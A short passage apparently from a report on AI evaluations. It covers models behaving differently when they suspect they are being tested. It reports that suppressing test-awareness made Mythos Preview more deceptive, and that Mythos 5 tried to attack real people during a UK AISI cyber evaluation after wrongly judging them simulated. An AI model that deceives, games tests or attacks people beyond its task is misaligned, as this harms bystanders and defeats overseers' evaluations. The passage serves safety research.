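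Interventions can help show whether a model's awareness of being tested affects its behavior. When researchers suppressed Mythos Preview's representations of being tested, the model became more deceptive, and the increase was larger than in other recent models. This is good evidence that awareness had been improving its test results. But researchers must first find the right representations, and they need another behavioral test to measure the effect of suppressing them.

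An account deduced from the weights would avoid this problem, because the weights are the same whether or not the model suspects a test. But it would have to cover the model's behavior in both cases, and nobody has such an account of a frontier model.

When a model suspects it is being tested, a pass loses much more of its value as evidence than a failure does. In July 2026, during one of UK AISI's cybersecurity evaluations, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but gave invalid reasons for this. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behavior in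 a test as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation.
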